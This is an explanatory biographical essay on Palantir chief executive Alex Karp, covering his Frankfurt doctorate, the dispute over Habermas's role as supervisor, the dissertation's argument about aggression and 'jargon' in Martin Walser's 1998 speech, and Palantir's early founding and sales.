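# Alex Karp: from a Frankfurt doctorate in social theory to chief executive of Palantir

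## How did Karp get from Haverford and Stanford Law School to a doctorate in Frankfurt?

Alexander Caedmon Karp (born 2 October 1967) is an American businessman and the chief executive of Palantir Technologies. Palantir, a US company incorporated in 2003, sells software that joins an organisation's separate data sources so that people can search, analyse and act on them. Its users include armed forces, intelligence services, police, the US immigration authorities and manufacturers. According to DW, the name comes from the "seeing stones" in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Karp took a philosophy degree at Haverford College in 1989, a law degree at Stanford in 1992 and a doctorate in social theory at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2002. He has run Palantir since its early years, and its shares began trading publicly in 2020.

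The doctorate is the unusual item on that list. The Frankfurt School is the group of thinkers around Frankfurt's Institute for Social Research who combined Marx, Freud and sociology to criticise modern society. The historian Martin Jay (*Martin Jay's Habermas*) counts Max Horkheimer, Theodor W. Adorno and Herbert Marcuse among the leaders of its first generation, and Jürgen Habermas as the most illustrious figure of the second. Their social theory, called critical theory, aims to expose domination as well as to describe society. Where a conventional sociologist might ask how many people put up with an unfair arrangement at work, a critical theorist would also ask why they do and who gains. In *Jürgen Habermas Still Believes in Modernity* (2025), an interview for *The Nation*, Daniel Steinmetz-Jenkins traced the tradition to Marxism, psychoanalysis and the critique of power and ideology, and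 Habermas pointed to a 1937 essay by Horkheimer and Marcuse as its founding document.

Habermas was a major public intellectual as well as a leading academic. *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky, 2026) traces his public career from a newspaper attack on Martin Heidegger in 1953, when Habermas was 24, to a last essay on Europe in November 2025. He died in March 2026, aged 96. Having studied under him is a considerable credential, which is why people have argued over whether Karp did.

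### Philadelphia, Haverford and Stanford

Karp told David Rubenstein in a World Economic Forum podcast that he was born in New York, grew up in the suburbs of Philadelphia and went to Central High School, the local magnet school (a public school that draws selected pupils from a wide area). He graduated in 1985. His parents were active in the civil rights movement, and he went to many protests when he was young. He continued this at Haverford, a small liberal arts college outside Philadelphia, as an antiracist student activist.

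Karp also found his intellectual direction at Haverford. He credits three teachers there, Mark Gould, Richard Bernstein and Kathleen Wright, with introducing him to pragmatism, psychoanalysis and the Frankfurt School in *My Time with Jürgen Habermas, Europe's 'Last Intellectual'* (2026), an essay for Politico after Habermas's death. They also had him read sociologists who built large theoretical systems, among them Émile Durkheim, Max Weber and the American Talcott Parsons. Books by Gould and Bernstein still appear in the bibliography of the dissertation he submitted some thirteen years after leaving the college.

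Karp calls his three years at Stanford Law School "somewhat plodding" and remembers classmates eager for jobs at law firms, while he wanted to become an academic. At Stanford he became friends with Peter Thiel, later the co-founder of Palantir and its key early investor. Both were exasperated with the law school and liked arguing about politics. Thiel recalled that Karp was more the socialist and he more the capitalist, and that Karp was always applying Marx's theory of alienated labour to the people around them. In that theory, workers come to feel estranged from their work because its product and purpose belong to somebody else. Thiel, who was born in Frankfurt, was reportedly the only person to support Karp's plan to take a doctorate there.

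### Why Germany

Karp says he went to Frankfurt because he wanted to be a scholar, the Frankfurt School interested him, and Habermas was there. In his last semester at Stanford, he wrote to ask whether he could study with Habermas. Habermas's assistant sent an unenthusiastic reply, Gould and Bernstein vouched for Karp, and Karp bought a one-way ticket. He had begun learning German only in his final year of law school, at the Goethe Institute in Paris.

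The work he did in Germany suggests a further motive. Almost all of it concerns how a country with Germany's culture could have produced the Holocaust and what in ordinary social life had allowed it. His one academic journal article is about the perpetrators. For his dissertation he chose an early text by Parsons, partly because Parsons had written it with Germany and the Holocaust in mind, and he added a book by the philosopher Helmuth Plessner on the cultural conditions that favoured the fall into barbarism.

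Karp dates his arrival to the summer of 1992. Other biographical accounts put his Frankfurt years between the mid-1990s and 2001, and the literary scholar Jens Martin Gurr, in *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities* (2026), places his study with Habermas in the late 1990s. The later dates may refer to his research rather than his arrival, since he had to speak English at his first meeting with the professor and would have needed time before he could do much research in German. However, only Karp's own recollection supports the 1992 date.

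### Karola Brede and the Sigmund Freud Institute

Karola Brede, a sociologist and social psychologist who taught at Goethe University, shaped Karp's research more than any other scholar. She had belonged to the Sigmund Freud Institute since 1967, and Karp worked there as a research associate. The institute is a Frankfurt centre for psychoanalysis, separate from the Institute for Social Research but with overlapping people and interests.

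Aggression had been one of the institute's main subjects for decades because its origins were a political question in West Germany after 1945. Freud had never settled whether human beings have an inborn drive to destroy, meaning an inner pressure that pushes them to do so. If everyone has such a drive, then Nazi violence was an extreme case of something universal, and critics feared that this came close to excusing it. The radicals of the 1960s preferred to blame an authoritarian upbringing, which a freer society could abolish. Alexander Mitscherlich, the institute's first director, looked for compromises between the two positions. His colleague Klaus Horn thought the choice was a mistake, because biology and culture continuously shape each other and neither can be named as the single source of what people do.

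Brede's work grew out of this debate. In 1976 she published a critique of Konrad Lorenz, the zoologist whose bestseller *On Aggression* had helped to start it. In a 1995 book on working life she criticised Habermas. She argued that because he had built his theory of communication around what speakers intend, he could not see how much unconscious aggression affects social life. Karp's chosen supervisor therefore disagreed with Habermas, the man people assume supervised him, about the subject of Karp's thesis.

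Karp and Brede were publishing together by 1997. Their article in *Psyche*, a German psychoanalytic journal, discussed *Hitler's Willing Executioners*, the 1996 bestseller in which Daniel Goldhagen argued that ordinary Germans took part in the murder of the Jews because they shared an "eliminationist" antisemitism, a hatred that aimed at removing Jews altogether. Many historians attacked the thesis. Karp and Brede asked how one could defend it, and answered that this form of antisemitism can be understood only with the help of Freud's theory. Two years later Brede edited a volume of the institute's proceedings on the theory of drives. Karp wrote its introduction and contributed a chapter on Parsons, which he reused almost unchanged in his dissertation. Brede told him he could write the dissertation in English, but Karp said it mattered to him to write it in German.

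### Did Habermas supervise him?

The usual story is that Karp studied under Jürgen Habermas in Frankfurt, or something close to that. The website of Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, describes Karp as having a PhD in philosophy from Frankfurt, "where he studied under Jürgen Habermas and other leading intellectuals". *Alex Karp Goes to War* (Levy, 2026), in *Wired*, also describes him as having a philosophy PhD and names "the legendary" Habermas as his teacher.

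The title page of Karp's dissertation, *Aggression in der Lebenswelt* (2002), lists Brede as first referee (*Gutachter*) and Hans-Joachim Busch, a younger colleague of hers who had edited Klaus Horn's collected writings, as second. Referees formally assess a German dissertation, and the first is usually the supervisor. Habermas's name does not appear on the page. Karp submitted the work to the department of social sciences. Many profiles say his doctorate is in philosophy, probably because the degree is called *Doktor der Philosophie*, a title as broad in German as "PhD" is in English.

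The bibliography has six entries for Habermas, one of them a book that Karp listed twice. They show only that Karp read Habermas, as any student of social theory in Frankfurt would have. The dissertation has no acknowledgements from which to learn more.

Karp's memoir is the source for who read his drafts and ran his seminars, which a title page does not show. He writes that he first met Habermas at the Institute for Social Research, after waiting an hour with two dozen other students, and that they talked mostly about Parsons. By his account, he then spent several years in Habermas's colloquium (the regular seminar in which a German professor's advanced students present their work) and had dozens of meetings about his research. Eventually he sent Habermas about 40 pages in German. On 10 August 2000 he received a three-page typed reply, which Brede had forwarded by fax. Habermas criticised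 the draft in detail and, in Karp's words, declined "to continue on as my adviser". Brede "kindly stepped in", and Karp received his doctorate on 14 November 2002.

Michael Steinberger's 2025 biography of Karp, *The Philosopher in the Valley*, describes a more limited refusal, in which Habermas declined to be the dissertation's second reader.

Karp and Steinberger agree that Habermas refused to supervise the doctorate, and the title page supports them, so the claim that he supervised it is false. "Studied under" is defensible if it means that Karp attended the colloquium and got advice from Habermas, though the evidence for how much he did of either comes mainly from Karp. Gurr also writes that Habermas refused, but his source for Karp's hurt at the refusal is a German version of the same essay, so he adds little independent support.

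The accounts conflict over the role Habermas gave up. Either he withdrew as adviser after years of supervision or he declined to act as second examiner, and unless Karp made two requests, only one of these can describe the letter of August 2000. The sentences quoted from it do not settle the matter, because they concern the draft's argument. The surrounding facts favour Steinberger's account. By the time Habermas wrote, Brede had been Karp's co-author for three years and had already published, in a volume she edited, what became the dissertation's chapter on Parsons. The refusal also came through her fax machine. She therefore seems unlikely to have stepped in only afterwards. Perhaps Karp thought of Habermas as his real adviser while Brede did most of the advising, in which case both accounts would be honest.

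His essay is also a little careless with facts. Karp gives Parsons's birth year as 1909 instead of 1902, and he puts the doctorate "nearly two years" after a letter that was written two years and three months before it. These slips don't discredit the memoir, but they are a reason to prefer the documents where the two disagree.

Karp says Habermas refused because he disagreed with the draft's approach to the literature. In one more specific quoted passage, Habermas wanted to know how Karp's idea of drives differed from that of Parsons, for whom drives have biological roots but interest the sociologist only once culture has shaped them into needs that people can interpret. Habermas had moved away from psychoanalysis in the 1970s, and Karp was bringing it back to him through an institute that had never abandoned it. Habermas also told Karp, "You simply cannot compete with literary critics and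 theorists" who had recently written on the subject. This could refer to a long essay on Rainer Werner Fassbinder's film *Martha*, which Karp mentions in his introduction as an example he abandoned, or to the speech by the novelist Martin Walser that he used instead.

### The Habermas other students knew

In Karp's account, Habermas smokes cigarillos, calls people on the left and right "idiots" and "half-idiots", and sends students out of his office in tears. John Ganz, in *Habermas's Bastards*, objects that other students and colleagues remember a very different man, who was patient, unpretentious and generous with his time. Ganz wonders whether Habermas just didn't like Karp very much.

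Jay's experience supports Ganz's account. He came to Frankfurt in January 1969 to research a dissertation on the Institute for Social Research, and found Habermas generous with time and advice even though Habermas was not a central figure in that history. But Jay was not asking Habermas to supervise his thesis, which Habermas rarely agreed to do. A reader commenting on Ganz's article cites a 2022 interview in which Habermas said he had supervised barely more than a dozen doctoral students in his whole career. If that is right, he normally refused, and his refusal of Karp can be explained without personal dislike. Habermas also gave Karp three typed pages of detailed criticism on a 40-page draft before turning him away, which was rather generous for a professor. Karp partly concedes this when he praises Habermas for being "so productively unsparing".

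### Constitutional patriotism

The essay also records a political disagreement. Habermas championed *Verfassungspatriotismus*, or constitutional patriotism, which is loyalty to the principles of a democratic constitution rather than to a nation or a culture. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), in an otherwise hostile obituary, says that the young West German state needed a basis for legitimacy that did not rely on a discredited nationalism, and calls Habermas's contribution "a genuine service".

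Karp calls the vision noble but "strikingly premature and misguided". He argues that an identity separated from family and culture has proved too thin to command people's allegiance, and he cites the mounting pressure on the European project that Habermas had championed. In his view, rational public debate needs a national and cultural source. He allows that Habermas may yet prove right, but fears it will not be in our time.

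Ganz replies that Habermas believed in civic patriotism because he had seen what "blood and soil", the Nazi doctrine of a people bound by descent and land, had done to Germany and the world. This is a fair objection to Karp's description of Habermas's ideal as "disembodied", since constitutional patriotism grew out of a particular national history and was an attempt to live with it. Karp's criticism is also in tension with an earlier passage of his essay, where he admires the United States as a nation in which belonging did not depend on blood or soil, and believes Habermas secretly revered it for that. Karp could answer that a newcomer can join a culture but not a bloodline, though he doesn't develop the point.

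Karp writes that he "believed, and still believes" this, which would date the disagreement to his student years. Ganz asks whether the turn to nationalism caused the break with Habermas or followed from it. Karp quotes nothing from the letter of 2000 that bears on the question. The dissertation partly supports his account. In it he insists that a shared, internalised culture shapes both individuals and how they deal with one another, and he faults Adorno for neglecting it. But he uses the idea to criticise Walser, who had complained in 1998 that intellectuals kept reproaching Germans with the Holocaust, and Gurr finds the thesis "distinctly leftist in orientation". Karp did think that culture held people together, but he was worried by how it did so in Walser's case.

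## What does his dissertation argue, and does it foreshadow Palantir?

Karp's dissertation starts from the observation that people feel better after making certain plainly irrational statements. He thinks the irrationality itself brings the relief. A statement that contradicts itself lets a speaker profess the rules of his culture while expressing a wish that those rules forbid. His listeners don't punish him and, if anything, accept him more warmly, since many of them have the same wish. Following Adorno, Karp calls this kind of speech "jargon", a use of the word that has little to do with its usual meaning of technical vocabulary.

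The title translates as "Aggression in the Lifeworld". The lifeworld is the shared everyday background of meanings and habits that people take for granted when they deal with one another, and Karp wants to know how aggression gets into it without wrecking it. He sets one example in a cigar shop. A man in advertising, who doesn't enjoy smoking, wants a cigar to impress his new girlfriend. The salesman takes him for a fop and recommends a bad, overpriced one. He is on a fixed salary, so he gains only the pleasure of humiliating a customer. Both men behave as a sale requires, and the sale goes through. (Karp had some experience here: by his own account he sold Cuban cigars to Frankfurt bankers in his student days.)

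In the shop the hostility stays private. With jargon, a whole group expresses its hostility together, in respectable words.

### Parsons, Adorno and Plessner

Karp uses Talcott Parsons to explain why adults mostly cooperate without anyone forcing them. As Karp reads him, Parsons combined Durkheim's observation that people feel bound by their society's moral norms with Freud's account of how children internalize such norms. A child at first wants only pleasure, then learns to want its mother's love, and through her and later figures absorbs the roles and meanings of the whole culture. Karp prefers this account to the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, who based social order on self-interest, because he thinks Hobbes's followers reduce modern societies to caricature.

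Parsons ends up absorbing Freud's drives into culture. Aggression becomes a mere side effect of upbringing, which grows when a child feels insecure or sees a sibling get more love. Karp calls this a watering-down, so he works from a 1947 essay that Parsons wrote before systematizing his theory and that keeps more of Freud. In that essay, Parsons argues that a child is not allowed to hate its family, so it represses the hatred and later turns it on a scapegoat outside the family, convinced that it is reacting reasonably to something the scapegoat did.

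Karp needs that mechanism, but he finds a gap in the definition that goes with it. Parsons defines aggressiveness as a disposition to injure other people's interests *illegitimately*, in breach of a moral order they share. The definition doesn't cover a society that makes aggression its norm, which is a large gap given that Parsons was writing two years after the fall of Nazi Germany.

Adorno's *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964) attacked the solemn vocabulary of post-war Germany, much of which came from Martin Heidegger. Words such as "authenticity" and *Geborgenheit* (a feeling of shelter and security) sounded deep whatever the rest of the sentence meant. Karp gives the example of people who talk about the care of "existence" instead of the economic inequality that leaves some without a home. Such talk gives a false answer to a real need and makes social arrangements look like fate, so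 nobody has to change them.

The vocabulary also marked anyone who could speak it as belonging to the group, and Karp sees aggression toward outsiders as the counterpart of the comfort it gave. Adorno says little about these outsiders, so Karp borrows the sociologist Georg Simmel's portrait of the stranger, who comes today and stays tomorrow. Because the stranger did not grow up with the group's rules, he can see that somebody made them, and insiders dislike being reminded of this.

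Karp found in Adorno's concept of jargon a way to describe aggression inside respectable language, which he could not get from Parsons, but he could not use the concept unchanged. He calls it a *Sammelbecken Adornoscher Dichtung*, a catch-basin for Adorno's poetry. He argues that Adorno doesn't explain how an illusion becomes part of a lifeworld and pays too little attention to why this one flourished in Germany.

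Karp draws on Helmuth Plessner to explain the German setting. Plessner argued that Lutheranism taught people to judge an act by the conviction behind it rather than by its success, and to look inwards for whatever mattered, so politics came to seem second-rate. He called this attitude *Weltfrömmigkeit*, roughly "worldly piety", and thought it shaped even Germans who had rejected religion or belonged to another church. Parliamentary democracy demands no spiritual commitment, and people brought up this way could not see the point of such a modest state. On this account, democracy failed partly because of the lost war and the economic crisis, but also because Germans had never absorbed its values.

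Karp adds an idea of his own, perhaps the best in the dissertation. He believes that democratic values have since taken root in Germany, so their opponents can no longer attack them openly and must make their case in democratic terms. Jargon should therefore become more useful as a democracy becomes more secure.

By this point Karp's concept of jargon differs a good deal from Adorno's. He uses the word for speech that relies on a culture everyone present has absorbed. The speaker professes that culture's norms, but speaker and audience also indulge a wish the norms forbid, and outsiders suffer for it.

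### Martin Walser in the Paulskirche

In October 1998 Martin Walser accepted the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in Frankfurt's Paulskirche, before much of the country's political and cultural elite. He complained that every day somebody confronted Germans with their "everlasting disgrace", and said he had learned to look away. He suspected the intellectuals who reminded them of it of wanting to hurt Germans, and of wanting to feel, for a moment, closer to the victims than to the perpetrators. He said Auschwitz was not suited to be a "moral cudgel". Ignatz Bubis, who led the Central Council of Jews in Germany, protested, and the argument went on for months.

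Karp says that Walser's central complaint is false, because nobody was forcing Walser to occupy himself constantly with mass murder, and that his sense of persecution had no basis. He relies on a distinction, taken from his chapter on Parsons, between coercion, power and influence. Coercion works by force or the threat of it. Power rests on obligations that people have accepted, with sanctions for those who break them, while influence carries no sanctions. Walser pictured the intellectuals as soldiers holding "moral pistols" to the people's chest, which would be coercion. Karp replies that they have power at most, and usually only influence.

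Karp thinks, however, that critics who only refuted Walser missed why the speech worked. It expressed a wish to hear no more about the Holocaust and, beneath that, a wish not to face its victims, of whom Bubis was a living reminder. Karp even counts Bubis's protest as part of the message, because his outrage made it plain to everyone that "we" did not want to see him any more.

Karp traces in detail how Walser got his listeners to share the wish. Walser begins by describing himself in the third person, as the man "chosen" for the prize. Everybody expects a critical Sunday speech from him, but he would rather say something beautiful. He says he might talk about trees, since that is no longer a crime now that so many of them are sick. (Bertolt Brecht had written in exile that a conversation about trees was almost a crime, because it meant silence about so many horrors.) Walser then moves from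 "he" to "I" and soon to "we", by which time the listeners have put themselves in his place. He tells them nothing new, but encourages them to bring their official attitude to German history into line with what they already think, and hitting back at the intellectuals counts as self-defence because they struck first.

Walser also gave them a respectable reason. He quoted Hegel on conscience as the deepest inner solitude, concluded that everyone is alone with his conscience, and compared routine remembrance to prayer that comes only from the lips. Karp recognises in this the Lutheran inwardness that Plessner described, although Walser was a Catholic. He also hears an old Christian reproach against Jewish law in Walser's contempt for ritual. Karp does not accuse Walser of antisemitic agitation, and he suspects that Walser did not know what he was echoing.

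This reading is clever, but it is a weak test of Karp's argument. He says he chose the speech to check the argument's explanatory power, yet he infers what the audience wished for almost entirely from Walser's text, often writing "I suspect". Somebody in the Paulskirche could have applauded because he thought official remembrance had gone stale, which is a defensible view. Karp gives no method for telling him apart from a listener who wanted the victims out of sight. If even Bubis's objection confirms the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

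Karp half admits the problem when he opens his last section by saying that it remains unanswered whether Walser designed the speech as an outlet for an aggressive audience. His theory also requires him to identify the genuine need that Walser recognised and distorted. He asks what that need was, spends a page on what Adorno meant by a need, and then begins a numbered list that has only one item. The dissertation has no concluding chapter, and its final pages seem rushed.

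### Did any of this lead to Palantir?

In 2020 the scholar Moira Weigel argued that the dissertation foreshadowed Palantir. Gurr quotes her as saying that Karp set out "an ideology" of identification and authentication shortly before Palantir began building software for them. She says he claimed to reveal "hidden identities and affinities", and the violence latent in them, by tracing patterns in language. *All your data belongs to us* (Vincent, 2025), a *New Statesman* review of Steinberger's biography, summarizes the other half of her argument. Adorno studied jargon to find the social problems it concealed, she argues, while Karp made the concept systematic and only mapped how hidden aggression binds communities together, much as data analysts map surface patterns without asking what causes them.

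Weigel has a point about the loss of critical purpose, and Karp anticipated it in his introduction, where he warns that giving up Adorno's premises might make the criticism less rigorous. Adorno wanted readers to see that arrangements they took for fate could change. Karp offers no such prospect and mainly asks why Walser's speech was effective. But he also strongly criticises the speech. He calls Walser's treatment of German history misleading and says that Walser used democratic language while shutting particular people out of the rights that democracy provides. Karp dropped most of Adorno's attack on economic domination but kept his objection to exclusion.

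The claim that the dissertation anticipates Palantir is weaker. Steinberger calls it "strained and implausible". Vincent thinks Steinberger misses the point, because the dissertation reveals a way of thinking that is "analytical but ahistorical". The dissertation is certainly analytical, but "ahistorical" is hard to reconcile with a chapter where Karp looks for the roots of Nazism in Luther, or with his complaint that Adorno neglects the particular culture he is writing about.

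The methods don't match either. Karp examined what the speaker left unsaid in a single speech, then looked for causes in drives and religion. Palantir's software does something more ordinary, which doesn't require Adorno's theory. Vincent paraphrases a CIA analyst who was pleased that a search for a name also turned up misspellings of it. Both methods are ways of finding connections that aren't obvious, but that similarity is too general to mean much, since detective work shares it.

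Evidence that the dissertation influenced Palantir could include an early design document, an engineer's recollection, or a remark by Karp tying the product to the thesis. Weigel offers a resemblance and the fact that the thesis came first. Vincent suggests, more modestly, that the dissertation shows Karp's ability to hear what people aren't saying. This is believable, and the ability would be useful to someone who has to win over customers, but Karp could have had it without writing about Parsons.

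### Selling out, a grudge, or Hegel

Gurr compares Weigel's explanation with two simpler ones, that Karp sold out for money and influence or that Habermas's refusal turned him against academic life. Supporters of either could cite a 2025 interview in which Karp said he had planned to be an academic "until I realized it was worthless". Gurr finds both too simple. Anyone who blames a grudge also has to explain why Karp stayed and finished the doctorate after the refusal. Karp denies that he sold out: "I didn't shift my politics." His denial doesn't settle the question, and neither explanation helps much in understanding the content of the thesis.

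Gurr proposes that Karp learned a way of arguing. Hegel used the word *Aufhebung*, which can mean cancelling, preserving and raising up, for the step in which a higher idea replaces two conflicting ones but keeps something of both. When an interviewer asked Karp in 2009 how Palantir reconciled its use of data with civil liberties, he answered, "Remove the contradiction and move forward." In 2018 he said that *Aufhebung* had strongly influenced both him and Thiel. In a 2022 Palantir promotional video, he explains that the company works in "a Hegelian way" to dissolve the contradiction between data protection and the fight against terrorism, but adds that this contradiction doesn't exist anyway.

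This is better evidence than Weigel's, because Karp himself connects Palantir with Hegel. But the link to his dissertation is Gurr's, and it rests on a list of seven pages where Hegel or the word *Aufhebung* appears. Most of those pages don't support it. *Aufheben* is also an everyday German verb for removing something or keeping it, and on five of the pages Karp uses it in roughly that way: people want an unbearable tension removed, Walser takes away his listeners' fear bit by bit, the unconscious preserves past events. The other two discuss the young Hegel as a source for Adorno. And when Karp describes his own attempt to combine Parsons with Adorno, he says that his definition of aggression does *not* resolve the contradiction between them but builds on it. Karp may well owe his use of Hegel to his education, but the evidence that it comes from this dissertation is thin.

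Karp's belief that politics needs roots in a shared culture is a firmer continuity, though his conclusion has changed. Following Plessner, he wrote in the dissertation that pride in belonging to a nation such as France or the United States is ultimately constitutional patriotism, an ideal he now rejects. He contrasted it with the German habit of appealing to a people older than the state, and he thought post-war Germans had formed real attachments to their democratic institutions. Vincent identifies "shared mythology" and "collective identity" as stock phrases of *The Technological Republic*, the 2025 book Karp wrote with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. The dissertation's last chapter, by contrast, examined how a collective identity can harm the people it excludes.

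### Does Karp now write jargon?

John Ganz has applied the dissertation's argument to Karp himself. Writing about the book in his newsletter, Unpopular Front, he wondered whether Karp was deliberately using jargon, in the dissertation's sense, to create a national community of his own, and answered, "Maybe, but the rhetoric is not stirring!" He was more definite a year later in *Habermas's Bastards*, where he writes that Karp relies on abstract language to disguise "rather nasty impulses", which is "exactly what his thesis diagnoses".

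Vague prose alone does not show that Karp uses jargon in his own sense of the term, which requires a forbidden wish and pious language to cover it. Much of his later aggression is undisguised, which makes it the opposite of jargon, even if one finds it repellent. According to Vincent, for example, he approvingly quoted to investors Samuel Huntington's view that the West rose through "its superiority in applying organised violence".

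A better candidate is a remark Karp made in 2025, which Gurr quotes: "No progressive ever has believed in an open border." Karp is claiming the values of the left for a company whose software supports deportations. The remark would fit his old prediction about people who have to argue in the language of values they are working against, but only if he is working against the values of the left, and he denies that he is.

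Ganz has the same difficulty interpreting Karp that Karp had with Walser. He quotes a passage from the Habermas essay in which Karp accuses the progressive left of "an obsession with theory at the complete expense of practice and results". Ganz takes this to mean that left-wing intellectuals care too much about black people, women and the poor. A reader commented under *Habermas's Bastards* that Karp might mean nearly the reverse, that the theorists had forgotten the actual welfare of the people they theorised about. Ganz and the reader disagree about what Karp privately wants, and Karp's dissertation contains no method for finding that out.

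## How did a social theorist come to run Palantir?

Karp's first business was the Caedmon Group, a London money management firm that he founded and gave his middle name. It invested in shares and start-ups for clients who included wealthy Europeans. The story goes that he started with $12,000 left to him by his paternal grandfather, did well on the stock market, and attracted rich people who wanted him to invest for them. Karp has said he only meant to make $250,000, go back to Berlin, and read and write as a dilettante.

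The story doesn't explain how Karp got his clients, who mattered far more than the inheritance because money managers earn most of their income from fees on other people's capital. The $12,000 would have had to grow about twentyfold to reach his target, and a good return on so small a sum doesn't usually persuade rich strangers to hand over their savings. He may have met some clients through the Frankfurt bankers he sold cigars to, but that is a guess.

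Karp also helped Peter Thiel, his friend from law school, raise money for Clarium Capital, the hedge fund Thiel set up after selling the payments company PayPal to eBay in 2002. Clarium bet on large economic movements, such as changes in interest rates and currencies. The work gave Karp practice in winning investors' trust and connected him to the firm where Palantir began.

### From PayPal's fraudsters to terrorists

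By 2001 PayPal was losing millions of dollars a month to criminals. According to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, anonymous chapter notes on Michael Steinberger's biography of Karp, PayPal's engineers built software to help investigators trace them and called it IGOR, after a Ukrainian fraudster. Joe Lonsdale, a former PayPal intern, then went to work at Clarium. He told the podcast Masters in Business (*Transcript*, 2024) that he had tried to hire his smartest friends there, but they thought finance was boring. They started a project based on PayPal's investigative tools instead.

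Thiel's idea was to use such tools against terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the FBI each held evidence that they failed to share. Suppose one agency has a phone number, another a visa application and a third a bank transfer. No single record looks alarming, but an analyst who can search all three databases together may find that the records are linked to the same man.

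Stephen Cohen was finishing a computer science degree at Stanford and working at Clarium when Thiel put the idea to him in mid-2004. In *The Path to Palantir*, Cohen (2013) recalled going straight from his last exam to a small office on Sand Hill Road, on what he called the first day anyone worked full time on Palantir. With Thiel's money, he, Lonsdale and the PayPal engineer Nathan Gettings built a prototype in about eight weeks, rushing to have it ready for a meeting with Gilman Louie, the president of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. Cohen admits that the prototype had more "lights and fireworks" than working machinery. Louie liked it, and joked that they had a bright future in video games if they couldn't help with counterterrorism.

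In-Q-Tel invested $1.25 million according to bbnotes, or about $2 million according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Thiel put in far more, roughly $30 million over the years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leak Reminds Us to Watch Palantir Because It Could Be Watching Us*. In-Q-Tel's introductions were probably worth more than its money. Every other week the engineers flew to Washington, showed officials the software, watched which parts they used, and went home to change it. Cohen made the changes so quickly that his government sponsor introduced him as "Mr. Two Weeks".

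### 2003, 2004 or 2005?

Cohen's account of those eight weeks does not mention Karp, and the published dates for Karp's arrival differ. Gibson (2026), in *Horseman of the Apocalypse*, says he has been chief executive for 23 years, which would mean since 2003. Steinberger (2026), in *El filósofo de Silicon Valley*, the Spanish edition of the biography, writes that Thiel approached Karp in 2004 and that Karp became chief executive soon afterwards. Prospect also gives 2004. The *Executive Management* page on Palantir's website says he has been chief executive since 2005 and a board member since 2003.

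Palantir has legally existed since May 2003, but Joe Philleo, in an essay reprinted in Philleo and Lonsdale's *Letters #28/29*, calls it "seemingly inactive" until Thiel paid for the prototype in 2004. Cohen's memory of the first full-time day is consistent with this, so a chief executive would have had no staff to manage in 2003.

Karp's directorship is harder to explain, because it begins a year before Thiel is supposed to have approached him. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus it filed before its shares began trading, repeats the 2003 date. The same document dates Cohen's board seat from 2005, so Palantir does not simply count every founder's service from its incorporation. Thiel may have put Karp on the board of a company that existed mostly on paper and offered him real work later. In his World Economic Forum interview with David Rubenstein, Karp recalled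 that Thiel asked him to co-found the company and that they did so "a year later". This would fit a first conversation in 2003, though he was dating it only roughly.

*Forbes* reported in 2013 that Lonsdale and Cohen first made Karp acting chief executive while they interviewed others for the permanent job. This would explain the gap between 2004 and 2005. If the report is right, he probably joined the board in 2003, started work in 2004 and formally became chief executive in 2005.

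"Co-founder" is an equally loose term. The usual list is Thiel, Karp, Cohen, Lonsdale and Gettings. The prospectus uses "Founders" only for Thiel, Karp and Cohen, who share special voting rights, but Lonsdale writes on his own website that he founded Palantir in 2003. Alexander Moore is a "founding employee" in the company's biographies, though he arrived in February 2005. Karp was a co-founder in the sense that he joined the leadership before Palantir had a finished product or an established business. He did not have the original idea or write the prototype.

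### Why Karp?

Karp had no training in computing or business. He told Rubenstein that at first nobody had asked him to be chief executive, and that "you just say yes" when someone makes you an offer that good.

Lonsdale and Cohen were engineers trying to sell software to intelligence officials, but Lonsdale was 21 and Cohen had just left university. Lonsdale told *Forbes* that they wanted someone a little older. Karp was in his mid-thirties, with a doctorate and contacts among European investors, and the founders noticed that he quickly understood technical problems and could explain them to non-engineers. They also met candidates with Washington careers or business degrees, but none impressed them. "Alex was a founder; you could feel it," Cohen said, in a remark that bbnotes quotes from the biography.

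Thiel had known Karp for more than a decade and had already trusted him to raise money. Vincent writes in a New Statesman review (2025) that Karp was recruited partly for his ability to sell Palantir's picture of a violent and unstable world in which data was the way to manage risk. Karp credits Thiel, saying that "no one else would have brought me in as a cofounder".

All of them are recalling the choice after it succeeded, and no one can check Cohen's feeling. The more ordinary reasons are more convincing. The team already had engineers and needed someone to talk to customers and investors. An experienced executive might also have hesitated to join a company with one backer and an eight-week-old prototype, and Thiel risked very little by trying Karp out as acting chief.

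### What Karp did and what he left to others

Thiel supplied the idea and the early money and chaired the board, but Steinberger writes that he never had a role in daily operations. Journalists nevertheless often called the company "Peter Thiel's Palantir". Steinberger thinks Karp cooperated with the biography mainly because he wanted recognition as the person most responsible for Palantir's success. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how the book divides the credit.

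Karp's main work was selling. Melody Hildebrandt, who took part in sales meetings, remembered that he drew circles and smiley faces when he was supposed to be discussing data integration, and that customers said yes. Keeping them was harder, and Home Depot dropped Palantir in 2017, mainly because of the price. His charm also didn't work on every government agency. Lonsdale says officials want something innovative that everyone else is already using, which makes the first sale nearly impossible. He says special operations units got Palantir past this problem because they had money and their lives depended on good information.

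Karp could also be rude about his clients. At a staff meeting in August 2015, according to a news report reposted by Small Wars Journal, he called the CIA "recalcitrant" and said he was happy that Palantir and the National Security Agency had parted ways. He added that the CIA might not like Palantir, but once the whole world was using it, "They'll have no choice." The remarks suggest that Palantir got on less well with the CIA, whose fund had backed it, than its reputation implied.

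*Palantir boss Alex Karp hires people in less than 2 minutes* (Pringle, 2024) describes Karp interviewing applicants personally and deciding almost at once. In 2013 Cohen was also meeting as many as 50 candidates a week, and he tried to see everyone the company hired. Lonsdale offered the first 200 recruits a choice between a higher salary and more shares, with a table of what the shares might one day be worth. People mocked him for including a company value of $5 billion, but by the time of his 2024 interview Palantir was worth about $82 billion.

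Karp called Palantir "an artists' colony" and described his own eccentricity as a "bonding mechanism". Managers called employees hobbits and described the company's purpose as "saving the Shire", the hobbits' peaceful homeland in Tolkien's novels, by which they meant defending the West. From the start Palantir refused to do business in China or Russia, which puzzled some investors. Cohen was eccentric too. In the memoir *Reflections on Palantir*, former employee nabeelqu remembers him chewing ice throughout a conversation in an office chilled to 60 degrees Fahrenheit.

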